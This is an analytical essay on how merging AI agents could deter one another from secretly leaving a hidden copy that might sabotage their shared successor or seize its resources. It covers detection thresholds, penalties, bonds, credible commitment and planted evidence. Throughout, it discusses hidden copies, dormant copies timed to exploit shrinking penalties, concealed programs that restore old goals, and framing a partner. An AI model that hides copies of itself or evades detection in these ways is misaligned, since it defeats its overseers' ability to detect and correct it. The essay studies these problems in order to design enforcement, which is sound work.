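Suppose that a single copy could overturn the settlement, for example by sabotaging the successor and seizing its factories, and that this would leave B 1,000 worse off. B can then accept only a risk of just under 1 percent. Assume that the penalty is nine times the gain and that searches detect a copy 20 percent of the time. This detection rate is twice the deterrence threshold, so a calculating A stays honest. But if one agent in ten cheats regardless, as before, B's average payoff from merging is about −72, so B should refuse to merge.

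An agent that would cheat whatever the odds of being caught may still be rational. Dai's paperclip AI has nothing more to lose once it has lost a lottery over the successor's goals. Another agent might be sure, rightly or wrongly, that no search could find its hiding place.

B has no good way to make its searches ten times better, because it cannot list the places where a file might be. With 20 percent detection, B would accept the deal only if it believed that at most about 1.2 percent of agents like A would cheat. It might come to believe this if it can examine A's goals and beliefs closely enough. B would be looking for agents that cannot be deterred because of their payoffs or overconfidence. This is easier than finding a copy, but still difficult when A chooses what to show.

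It may be more practical to limit the harm. The successor could keep firm control of whatever a copy would need to overturn the settlement, as the draft AI agreement does with large groups of chips. It could also try to pass Nitze's test by finding a copy before it becomes dangerous. In the example, B needs a detection probability of 91 percent, but detection can come after the merger as long as the successor still has time to stop the copy. Reaching 91 percent takes 23 years if the successor has a 10 percent chance of finding the copy each year, and about 120 years if the chance is 2 percent. This assumes that the searches can reach the copy.

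A state that loses confidence in a treaty can withdraw and rearm, but B cannot withdraw once it has shut down. It therefore has to judge all of this in advance, including how well the successor will search and whether the successor will be strong enough to respond. A has to make the same judgement about B, and the merger goes ahead only if both are satisfied.

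## What a successor agent could take away

By the time a successor finds a hidden copy, A, the agent that made it, has shut down as the agreement required, so nobody can fine A or lock it up. The threat of a penalty can still influence A beforehand, but only if the penalty would damage something that A cares about and expects to outlast it. A dying parent, for example, may obey the law to protect what the children will inherit. Dai's paperclip AI wants the universe to contain paperclips, so a successor can penalize it by making fewer of them, even after it has shut down.

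An agent might instead regard the copy as itself and care about its survival. Threatening to delete the copy would not deter such an agent, because deletion would leave it no worse off than if it had complied and been shut down without a copy. The penalty has to be a reduction in what the successor does for A's aims.

### The share as the penalty

The following model applies the deterrence threshold to this case. It does not come from the literature on inspection games, and its numbers are invented. An outcome scores 0 for A if the successor does nothing for A's aims and 1 if it devotes all its resources to them. For simplicity, the successor spends a fraction w of its resources on A's aims, and A values every unit equally, so an honest A scores w.

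An undetected copy adds d, so A's aims get w + d in total. If the successor detects the copy, it can seize it and stop working for A's aims altogether, which leaves them with 0. A is then worse off by w than if it had complied. The penalty b is therefore at most w, and the detection probability has to be at least

d / (d + w).

| A's share (w) | What a copy would add (d) | Detection probability needed |
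|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

In the second and fourth rows, the copy could seize everything, so d = 1 − w. The sum in the denominator is then 1, and the threshold is 1 − w, which is B's share. If A holds a tenth of the successor, it has a lot to gain from a coup and little to lose, so B would have to detect A's copy nine times out of ten. A would have to detect B's copy only one time in ten. The two requirements always add up to 100 percent, and a more equal merger moves both toward 50 percent.

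Many of the earlier examples assumed a penalty nine times the gain. With equal shares, the successor can impose such a penalty only if a copy would add at most about 0.056. With a share of 0.1, that limit falls to about 0.011.

The result also depends on how A values resources. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of the resources devoted to its aims, the first half is worth more to it than the second. Deterring an agent that has half the resources and could seize the rest then takes a 29 percent chance of detection, instead of the 50 percent needed if it valued every unit equally. For an agent with a tenth of the resources, the figure is 68 percent instead of 90. An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips gains nothing from a copy if the successor is certain to make that many, and risks nothing by trying to make a copy if the successor is certain to fall short.

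### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people *judgment proof* if they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm will lose only $30,000, and so will be as careful as if the harm had been $30,000. An electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because most of that damage would fall on others. In Shavell's model, injurers with very few assets take no care. Limited liability deliberately creates the same problem, since shareholders of a company that cannot pay its debts lose only what they invested.

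A copy of A could do enormous harm to B's aims, but the successor can take back only the merged agent's share, w. Similarly, a company can pay damages only up to the capital it holds.

Violators may escape a penalty because nobody catches them or because they cannot pay it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" interchangeably for these two problems, and propose keeping them apart. In the inspection game, being hard to catch lowers p and being unable to pay lowers b. An agent with a small share and a good hiding place is harder to deter for both reasons.

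Some of the remedies Shavell discusses have counterparts in a merger. One is to let people take part in a risky activity only if they own enough to pay for the harm they might do. B could likewise refuse to merge with agents whose share would be too small. If searches detect 20 percent of copies and a copy would add 0.05, the minimum share is 0.2. The drawback is that this rule also excludes harmless parties. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but would cause only $100,000 on average. A requirement to own $2 million would exclude operators who could easily pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) returns to this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

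Compulsory insurance, another remedy, makes people pay for the average harm they cause. An insurer that can see how careful they are can reward care with a lower premium, but otherwise insurance weakens the incentive to be careful. No insurer could see whether A had copied itself, so insurance would not deter A, though it might make up for the harm a violation did to B's aims.

Courts can also make someone else pay, such as the employer of the person who did the harm. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if the other party has assets and can control the injurer. In a merger of many agents, punishing another agent as well could raise b above w even if that agent has no control over the injurer. Suppose A has a share of 0.1 and another agent, C, which also wants paperclips, has a share of 0.3. A does not care who makes the paperclips. If the successor would take away both shares if it found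 A's copy, b rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the threshold for a copy that adds 0.05 falls from 33 to 11 percent. C would have good reason to refuse these terms, because it would be punished for something it may have been unable to prevent.

### Paying more, and paying later

The most direct way to raise b is to give A more to lose. Economists have studied this mainly as a way to keep police officers and employees honest. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how to pay officials who might take bribes. In the model, as Olken (2017) presents it in *Corruption Lecture*, an official who is caught loses the job and has to live on the wage available elsewhere. Suppose a bribe is worth $1,000 and the chance of being caught is 20 percent. The official stays honest if the job pays at least $4,000 more than the alternative, because the expected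 loss from being caught (0.2 × $4,000) then at least equals the expected gain from the bribe (0.8 × $1,000).

By the same reasoning, B could offer A a larger share than bargaining alone would give it. If searches detect 20 percent of copies and a copy would add 0.05 to A's share, raising that share from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to deter copying. B gives up 0.1, which may be less than it would lose in a war. If a copy could seize everything, A would need a share of 0.8, which B would be very unlikely to accept.

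A government can recover the cost of high wages by charging new officials an entrance fee, as the online summary *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016) notes. An official who has paid $4,000 to join and earns it back over a career has the same reason to stay honest as one who is overpaid. A pension that officials forfeit for misconduct gives the same incentive by paying part of the wage late. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory to police officers in the United States.

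A *bond* is a deposit that its owner loses for breaking the rules. In the simplest model in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989), the bond must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the probability of detection. For a gain of $50 and a 5 percent chance of detection, that is $1,000. A firm that could demand bonds of any size would spend nothing extra on catching cheats, just as Becker's government would hardly pay for police.

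Real firms behave very differently. In 1983, about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and few firms asked new employees for a deposit. Dickens and colleagues doubt that workers' lack of cash explains this, because firms do not take even the cash that workers have. They find it more plausible that the law restricts penalty clauses and that harsh schemes damage morale. Neither obstacle obviously applies to two AI agents.

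The shortage of cash is a bigger obstacle for a merging agent than for a worker. A worker can post a bond out of savings, but A hands all its resources to the successor, and everything it gets in return is already counted in w. A bond therefore cannot raise the post-merger penalty above w unless A has something of value that the merger left out.

A bond can help while B is still searching before the merger. Without one, B can only call off the deal if it finds a copy, and A goes back to being a separate agent. Suppose that A's aims would get 0.5 from merging and 0.4 from staying separate. The penalty for being caught is then 0.1, so deterring a copy that would add 0.1 requires a 50 percent chance of detection. If A also had to deposit resources worth 0.2 that it would forfeit if caught, the penalty would be 0.3 and the required chance would fall to 25 percent.

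After the merger, the problem is keeping the penalty as large as w. A successor that spends A's share steadily over a century has spent half of it after 50 years, so if it finds the copy then, it can withhold only the other half. With w = 0.5 and d = 0.05, b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the threshold rises from 9 to 17 percent. A dormant copy could exploit this by staying in storage until year 90, when b is only 0.05 and the threshold for the same gain is 50 percent.

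Employers face a version of this difficulty. Henderson and Spindler, in *Corporate Heroin*, argue that the fear of never finding another job keeps employees honest only until they have saved enough to retire. They suggest that one reason firms give executives perks and loans is to discourage saving.

The successor could instead spend its first decades building factories that can make either paperclips or staples, and serve both agents' aims later. It could then still withhold either agent's share as a penalty while it searched. But an agent that values each year at 95 percent of the one before would value a share delivered after 50 years at less than 8 percent of the same share delivered now, so it would accept the delay only if the factories multiplied its share in the meantime. The agents would also have to trust the successor to last that long.

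The gradual handover in the four-step merger protects each agent if the other stops transferring resources. The agents can add to this protection by building the successor to pursue A's aims alone if only A hands over its resources. But these safeguards depend on what both agents can see, and a hidden copy does not interrupt the handover. A slow handover also makes the penalty for hiding a copy smaller at first. If A has transferred a tenth of its resources when B finds the copy, the successor can withhold only that tenth.

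### Deposits that a program destroys

Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain together), uses bonds on a large scale. The owner of each *validator*, a computer that checks new entries, deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. If the validator cheats, the network can destroy part or all of the deposit, which is called *slashing*.

The project's own guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences for validators: proposing two different blocks of entries for the same time slot, voting for two competing blocks, and casting a vote that contradicts an earlier one by "surrounding" it, which would in effect change history. Each offence involves signing two messages that no honest validator would sign together. Anyone who has both messages can prove the offence, and the software imposes the penalty without a judge.

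When a validator is slashed, the network immediately destroys 1/4,096 of its deposit, or about 0.0078 ether out of 32, under Ethereum's *Electra* specification. Removing the validator then takes 36 days, and Figment's *Beyond the Basics* estimates that it loses about 0.05 ether more in that time for failing to vote. On day 18, the network also applies a *correlation penalty*, which takes a share of the validator's deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits that belong to validators slashed at around the same time.

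| Share of all deposits slashed together | Approximate loss for a validator with 32 ether |
|---|---|
| A single validator | 0.06 |
| 5% | 4.9 |
| 20% | 19.3 |
| One third or more | 32 |

A validator that cheats alone loses about 0.2 percent of its deposit, while validators that attack together in large numbers lose their entire deposits. One cheating validator can do little harm, but a third of all validators could disrupt the whole network.

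Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* records that the immediate penalty rose from 0.25 ether to 0.5 and then to 1, before an upgrade cut it to the present 0.0078. The same upgrade, explained in Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, let one validator hold up to 2,048 ether. At the old rate of one ether in 32, a validator holding that much would have lost 64 ether at once, and it now loses 0.5. In a design note on the change, the Ethereum contributor mikeneuder describes slashing as a credible threat but warns that needlessly high risks would discourage validators from combining their deposits, which the network wanted them to do.

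Honest owners do get slashed. On 10 September 2025, the network penalized 40 validators for conflicting votes, apparently because of an operator's mistake, as CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports. This can happen when an owner runs the same validator on two machines. The software cannot tell such an accident from an attack, and a heavy immediate penalty would fall mostly on people who made mistakes.

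Slashing works because cheating leaves signed messages that prove it, but a hidden copy of A does not have to sign anything. Even if the agreement gave A a secret signing key and treated any message signed with it after the shutdown as proof of a copy, the copy would never use the key. The successor would therefore have to judge ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained data centre running something that resembles A, and it could be wrong or deceived.

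### Wrongful seizure

A larger deposit gives its owner more to lose from a false accusation. Dickens and colleagues point out that an employer can call an honest worker a shirker and keep the bond. Sending the money to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, does not solve this, because the employer could still threaten to give the bond away unless the worker accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this worry limits most employers in practice, but it is more serious for A before the merger, because B is a potential rival and would benefit from facing a weaker A even if the deposit were destroyed.

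After the merger, B has also shut down, so it cannot use the deposit for extortion. But B could have planted a false copy of A beforehand for the successor to find. The successor's goals are a weighted sum of A's and B's, so removing A's aims leaves only B's and gives B A's share, w. If the successor discovers the fraud, B loses at most its own share, 1 − w. By the same formula as before, the chance of discovery has to exceed w to deter B. With equal shares, the successor would have to recognize at least half of all planted copies.

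The agents can remove this motive by having the successor destroy the forfeited share, or spend it on something that neither of them values. A still loses just as much, but B gains nothing. Destroying the share is wasteful, as is spending it this way, but either should rarely happen if the threat works.

The successor could still punish an innocent A by mistake, and a longer search makes this more likely. If the successor has a 0.1 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that A left a copy, it has a 9.5 percent chance of doing so within a century. An innocent A would then lose its whole share, as a guilty one would. With w = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the false-alarm version of the threshold rises from 9 percent to about 18 percent. The successor could reduce the damage by suspending A's share while it investigates and restoring it if the suspicion proves false.

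### Comparing the penalties

If the successor only seizes the copy and its resources, A's aims still end up with the share they would have had anyway, so b is zero and there is little deterrence. Seizure does, however, stop the copy from keeping its gains. If the successor withdraws A's share but cannot reach the copy, A's aims still get d, and the penalty is only w − d. The table compares combinations of penalties, assuming that the successor acts before a seized copy has achieved anything.

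| What the successor does on detection | w = 0.5, d = 0.05 | w = 0.5, d = 0.5 | w = 0.1, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes the copy only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seizes the copy and takes half of A's share | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Takes the whole share but cannot seize the copy | 10% | 100% | No deterrence |
| Seizes the copy and takes the whole share | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| Also harms A's aims by a further 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 60% |

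Where the table shows 100 percent, even certain detection would only make A indifferent. Failing to seize the copy matters more the more the copy could achieve. Taking half the share roughly doubles the threshold for a small copy, but it leaves the successor a heavier penalty to use against worse violations, such as a copy that has also kept factories.

Refusing to trade with a copy would help if the successor knew of the copy but could not reach it. Suppose the copy could add only 0.02 without trade, instead of 0.05. Refusal alone would not deter A, because A's aims would still get 0.52, compared with 0.5 from honesty. If A also lost its whole share, the threshold would be 9.4 percent, slightly better than the 10 percent in the table.

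The refusal is more useful if the successor applies it before finding anything, by dealing only with parties that can show who they are and where their resources came from. An undetected copy would then also be limited to 0.02, and the threshold would fall to about 4 percent. This lowers d, so it helps even when A's share is small. With w = 0.1, it reduces the threshold from 33 to 17 percent. But a copy that can build what it needs has little use for trade with the successor, just as a rich executive has little use for another job.

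Harming A's aims is the only one of these penalties that can push b above w without involving other agents. How much it can add depends on what A wants. For an AI that simply wants paperclips, the worst outcome is a universe without any, and the successor can bring that about by withdrawing the share and melting down the paperclips that already exist. An AI that wants to prevent something, such as the destruction of forests, has more to fear, because the successor could cause it. If A cared about the welfare of people or animals, the harm would fall on them, even though they had broken no agreement.

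The harm needed for deterrence can also be extreme. If agent A has a share of 0.1 and could seize everything, a 20 percent chance of detection deters it only if b is at least 3.6. The successor would have to threaten an outcome that A considers 3.5 times as bad as a universe devoted to A's aims would be good. A false alarm would then be a disaster, and an innocent A would have strong reasons not to merge at all. It would be safer for both agents to make sure that a copy could gain very little. If d were 0.01 instead of 0.9, about a 9 percent chance of losing its share would deter A, provided A believed that the successor would take the share away.

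## Would the successor carry out the penalty?

By the time the successor finds a hidden copy, A has already shut down, so taking A's share can't change A's decision to leave the copy behind. The successor could seize the copy and leave the share alone. If A expects that, the threat of losing its share won't deter it, however large the share is.

A threat is *credible* if the party that made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explored how people make threats and promises credible, often by giving up a choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

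In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten turned credibility into a formal test. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that would not be carried out. Suppose A leaves no copy because the successor's strategy is to punish A for leaving one. The successor then never has to punish anyone, and neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium even if the successor would rather forgive A after finding a copy. Selten also required each player's strategy to be the best choice from every later point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach. An equilibrium that meets this requirement is *subgame perfect*. To apply the test, one starts at the end of the game and asks what the successor would do if it found a copy.

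### The temptation to forgive

A successor has more reason to forgive than a judge or a tax inspector, because A's goals are part of its own. Suppose the shares are equal and each agent's satisfaction is the square root of the fraction of resources devoted to its aims. If the successor splits its resources evenly, it scores 0.5 × √0.5 + 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.71. If it gives everything to B's aims after finding A's copy, it scores 0.5, and if it destroys A's half, it scores about 0.35. A successor that maximizes this score will leave A's share alone.

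Dai hoped that merging would save some of the cost of enforcing contracts, but punishing a hidden copy is itself a form of contract enforcement, and the enforcer partly sides with the accused.

The copy may also have something to offer in return for forgiveness. In *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) uses a car loan to show how such bargaining can ruin an agreement. A bank lends a customer 11 to buy a car that is worth 12 to the customer but only 7 to the bank. The customer owes 12, and can either work, which brings in 15 at a personal cost of 5, or take it easy and earn 8. If the bank always repossesses the car after a default, the customer gets 10 by working and 8 by taking it easy, so the customer works and repays.

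Suppose the bank and the customer can renegotiate. After a default, the bank would rather accept a settlement of 8 than take a car worth 7. The customer therefore takes it easy, pays 8, keeps the car and ends up with 12. The bank would lose 3 on the loan, so it does not lend. Raising the debt to 30 would not help, because the customer would still pay only 8.

Rasmusen concludes that renegotiation undermines any punishment that destroys value instead of moving it from one party to the other. He suggests that this may be why American judges are less willing than the public to punish criminals, since extra years in jail cannot deter a crime already committed.

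Suppose that A, with a share of 0.5, has left a copy with resources worth 0.05 in a place that the successor knows about but cannot reach. The agreement requires the successor to destroy A's share, which would leave A's aims with only the copy's 0.05. The copy offers to give its resources to B's aims if the successor destroys only a tenth of A's share. B's aims would then get 0.55 instead of 0.5, and A's would get 0.45 instead of 0.05, so the successor has good reason to accept. But the deal lowers the penalty for leaving a copy from 0.45 to 0.05, which raises the detection probability needed to deter A from 10 to 50 percent.

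### Writing the penalty into the goals

An agent can make a threat credible by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI would only lose by rewarding her, so she does not expect the reward and treats the AI badly. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that it hates breaking its word, Alice can believe the promise, and the AI does better even by its original goals. The same change makes its threats believable. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested that an AI might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, to deter attackers.

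According to Miller and colleagues, this works only if others can observe at least part of the AI's goals. Those observers would have reason to suspect a trick, because the AI could hide a program that later restores its old goals. The AI's new self would not want that to happen, so Miller and colleagues expect such an AI to spend resources searching itself for anything its earlier self had hidden. A and B have an advantage because they write the successor's goals from scratch and can examine them together.

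They could make A's weight in those goals depend on the evidence about A's conduct. A successor that stopped making paperclips after finding A's copy would then give up nothing it values. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that two parties with different beliefs should want a shared agent whose weights change with the evidence, even if neither suspects the other of cheating.

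In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, also called Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake.

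A robot with fixed weights would not keep to the arrangement. Suppose it weights Alice and Bob equally and sees a red cake. Halving the cake scores 20 and giving all of it to Alice scores 15, so the robot would halve it, much as the successor forgives A. Critch and Russell show that the robot should multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot observes. A red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake.

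Evidence of a hidden copy can serve the same purpose as the cake's color. Suppose that A denies any plan to leave a copy and puts the chance that the successor will find evidence of one at 0.1 percent. B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A will leave a copy and a 20 percent chance that the successor would find it, so B puts the chance of finding evidence at 2 percent. If the shares start out equal, A's share falls to just under 5 percent if the successor finds evidence and rises to about 50.5 percent if it doesn't.

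An honest A would accept these terms because it expects to gain from them. A dishonest A has to accept them too, because refusing would reveal its dishonesty. If its copy would add 0.05 and the successor can seize it, the deterrence threshold is about 10 percent, so a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs, but the terms deter A even if it has lied about its own beliefs.

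Making the weights depend on evidence can go wrong if the successor can influence the evidence. In the square-root example, the successor scores 0.71 with equal weights, but would score 1 if all the weight moved to B's aims and it spent everything on them. A successor that cared only about its current score would want to find A guilty. Critch and Russell's rule avoids this because it uses the probability of each observation given the successor's actions. If the successor fabricated a copy, A and B would both expect it to find one, so the weights would not change.

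Critch and Russell warn that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after the evidence has settled their bets. They leave for later work the case where the parties keep some control after building the agent. A and B cannot back out once they have shut down, but a hidden copy of A could still interfere.

### A machine that cooperates only if everyone joins

Dai's formal model of a merger has a built-in penalty too. In the argument that followed the 2009 post on secure joint construction, another participant asked for a model precise enough to program, and Dai answered with a game:

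1. Each player sends a program to a "joint secure construction service".
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives.
3. Each player may transfer its resources to the machine, which then makes that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any players that kept their resources, play a prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In Dai's equilibrium, all players send the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if every player has transferred, and otherwise defects. If both players transfer, the machine makes both their moves and each gets 3. If only A transfers,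 the machine defects on A's behalf, and B can get at most 1.

The threat in this game is credible because defecting is the machine's best move against anyone who stays outside. The setup resembles *program equilibrium*, which the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In it, each player submits a program that can read the other's program and cooperates only if the two are identical.

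Dai assumes that the construction service is honest and tamper-proof, that the machine can identify the players and detect whether each has transferred resources, and that the resources move all at once or not at all. These simplifications are reasonable for Dai's aim of showing how AIs could enforce their agreements without courts, but they rule out a hidden copy.

Suppose A can transfer nearly everything and keep a copy of itself with the rest. The machine would still cooperate, because every player on its list has transferred. To make it react to a copy, the players would have to add a condition to its program, such as defecting if convincing evidence of a copy appears. That would make this an inspection game again. If an undetected copy would raise A's payoff from 3 to 4, and detection would cut it to 1, the chance of detection must be above one third to deter A.

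After the transfer, the machine also holds A's resources and pursues A's aims along with B's, so it would no longer be defecting against an outsider. Punishing A would set back some of the machine's own goals unless the players had written the penalty into those goals.

### A commitment that both sides can read

Agents can check a penalty in advance if they can read the successor's code. The discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, the LessWrong post where the four-step merger appeared, includes a proposal of this kind. Suppose A claims to have a hidden advantage that would help it win a war, and so wants a larger share, but revealing the advantage would destroy it. While A watches, B could build a successor that must give A the larger share if an agreed check confirms the claim. The agents could commit to a penalty for hidden copies in the same way.

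One participant objected that B would have to show A the successor's code, which would reveal B's own secrets, so the two would need a neutral arbiter, in effect a merged superintelligence, before they could bargain. Another objection was that A's hidden advantage might itself be a way to cheat on commitments.

Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. An agent could refuse, but others could draw conclusions from the refusal. In another of their examples, an AI known to be unable to lie defends a castle. If the castle were strong, the AI would say so, so the attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. An A that refused the examination would likewise look guilty, even if its secrets had nothing to do with copies.

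Secrecy is a particular problem for the search. A can't be sure that the successor won't mistake ordinary files for copies unless A can read the search methods, but reading them would show A where the successor won't look. A program that reveals only results could also help here, by running the methods on thousands of harmless files and reporting how many they flagged.

The gradual transfer partly answers the objection that a simultaneous shutdown invites defection, because an agent that keeps running after its partner has stopped has already handed over everything the partner could see.

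Binding commitments can also start conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may commit before they discover that their demands are incompatible. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how the advantage of committing early can push agents to commit before they have thought enough. A and B avoid part of this danger by building one successor together, but either could still commit to a demand before the bargaining starts.

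### Planted evidence

The more certain the penalty is, the more B can gain by planting a false copy of A. If A's forfeited share goes to B's aims and B loses its own share whenever a frame-up fails, B gains on average from planting a copy when the probability of success, s, is above 1 − w.

An agent with a small share of the successor therefore has the most to gain from framing its partner. If B holds a tenth, framing A benefits B on average when it succeeds more than one time in ten.

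The condition s > 1 − w applies if every failed frame-up ends in B's conviction. But the successor might dismiss the planted copy without finding out where it came from. If the successor accepts the copy with probability s and traces it to B with probability c, B gains from planting it when s × w is larger than c × (1 − w). With equal shares, B gains even with a 5 percent chance of success if the chance of exposure is only 4 percent.

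Planted copies also make real ones harder to prove. Suppose that A leaves a copy in 2 percent of mergers and the successor finds a fifth of them, while B plants one in 1 percent of mergers and the successor finds four fifths of them, because B wants them found. The successor then finds a genuine copy in 0.4 percent of mergers and a planted one in 0.8 percent, so two out of three copies it finds are planted. A genuine copy could therefore claim that B had planted it. If the successor believed the claim and gave B's share to A's aims, A would have gained from getting caught.

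To make a convincing fake, B needs A's code, which it might obtain while examining A before the merger. An examination that reveals only A's goals would prevent this. Otherwise, A could show B a version with small, harmless changes and record them in advance, so that a copy made from that version would implicate B. Mapmakers have caught plagiarists similarly, by adding streets that do not exist. But A could also frame B by hiding a copy of the altered version.

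### Transferring or destroying the forfeited share

Destroying the forfeited share removes B's motive to frame A, but it makes the penalty less credible, because the successor could do more for both agents' aims by sparing the share. The agents could also compromise by giving B a fraction t of the forfeited share and destroying the rest. Framing then pays when

s > (1 − w) / (1 − w + t × w).

The following comparison is not taken from the literature. It assumes that the successor traces every failed frame-up to B.

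| Part of A's share given to B | Amount destroyed if w = 0.5 | Success rate above which framing pays if w = 0.5 | The same if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Half | 0.25 | 67% | 18% |
| A tenth | 0.45 | 91% | 53% |
| None | 0.5 | Never pays | Never pays |

A's copy and the successor could renegotiate to save whatever the penalty would destroy. Giving B half of A's share instead of destroying all of it therefore halves the temptation to forgive, but moderately strengthens B's temptation to frame A. This compromise works much less well when A holds nine tenths, because B then gains a great deal even from a fraction of A's share.

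Firms face a similar choice when several people produce something together and nobody can tell who worked hard. One solution is to pay the whole team well if it reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that this gives a firm's principal, who is outside the team, the new role of running pay schemes that do not return all the output to the team. Rasmusen doubts that a team without such an outsider would throw away its output after producing 99 units instead of 100.

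If a third party existed, it could receive A's forfeited share and would then object to any deal that forgave A. But it might also plant evidence, and it would be hard to deter because it would have no share in the successor to lose. Dividing the forfeited share among a thousand recipients would make each recipient's motive a thousand times weaker.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, considers a company that wants to reward its current AI for safe and useful work. The AI cannot sue if the company breaks its word, so the company signs contracts with people the AI trusts, who promise to spend the reward as the AI asks. The AI has to trust those people, and to trust the courts to enforce a contract between humans. One commenter replied that the AI could hardly tell a real contract from a fake one, and another worried that such commitments would make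 blackmail more credible. Merging agents that know outsiders they trust could have them hold a deposit or pass on a forfeited share.

Without an outsider, A and B can write the destruction of the share into the successor's goals. When convincing evidence of A's copy appears, the weight w moves from A's aims to something neither agent cares about, such as carving patterns on a dead moon. The successor then wants the carvings as much as it used to want paperclips, so it has no reason to give the share back to A's aims. A and B have to accept in advance that this might happen by mistake.

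The successor also needs a rule for when it may change its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that each adopt both goals, weighted equally. A third AI, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. After two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time, the paperclip maximizer ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could refuse any change that would be worse by its earlier goals.

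If the successor allowed every change that benefited both A's and B's aims, it would accept the copy's offer to surrender in return for forgiveness, since both sets of aims would gain. It instead has to judge each change as A and B would have judged it before the merger, when knowing that the successor would forgive a copy would have encouraged each of them to leave one.

### Harming what the violator values

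A can lose at most w when its share is withdrawn, which may not be enough to deter agents with little to lose. The successor could also attack what they value, but if that meant people or animals, they would suffer after the violation had already happened, when their suffering could no longer prevent it. Withdrawing A's share may deprive them of help, but it does not make the successor their enemy. When the evidence might be planted, the successor could attack them even though A had kept the agreement.

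Such a penalty is also dangerous for B. Anyone who could forge the evidence could use the successor to harm whatever A cared about, and B might care about some of the same things. Other AIs might refuse to deal with a successor built to carry out the penalty, or try to destroy it.

A could also arrange in advance for the penalty to serve its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies and visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which increases the total number of paperclips, as it originally wanted. If A did this before the merger and hid a copy that kept the original goal, the successor's worst punishment would give the copy what it wanted.

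The Center on Long-Term Risk studies agreements that make conflict less destructive without changing what each side demands. Suppose two AIs' programs demand 50 and 80 percent of what they are dividing, and the clash would make one of them set off a doomsday device. The AIs could add a clause under which, if their demands clash, both keep them but fight without the device. Forgiving A in return for its copy's surrender would also make the conflict less destructive, but it would make leaving a copy more attractive.

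A *surrogate goal* is meant to make a threat less harmful without weakening it. Suppose A cares about animals and adopts the extra goal of keeping a certain number in a public ledger above zero. If A responds to a threat against the number as it would to a threat against the animals, the successor can threaten the number instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open when the parties would want such an arrangement. A counterpart may refuse it if the milder threat encourages the other side to demand more, and a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other commitments. B would also have to be sure that A really cared about the number. A copy that A had made before adopting the goal would care only about the animals.
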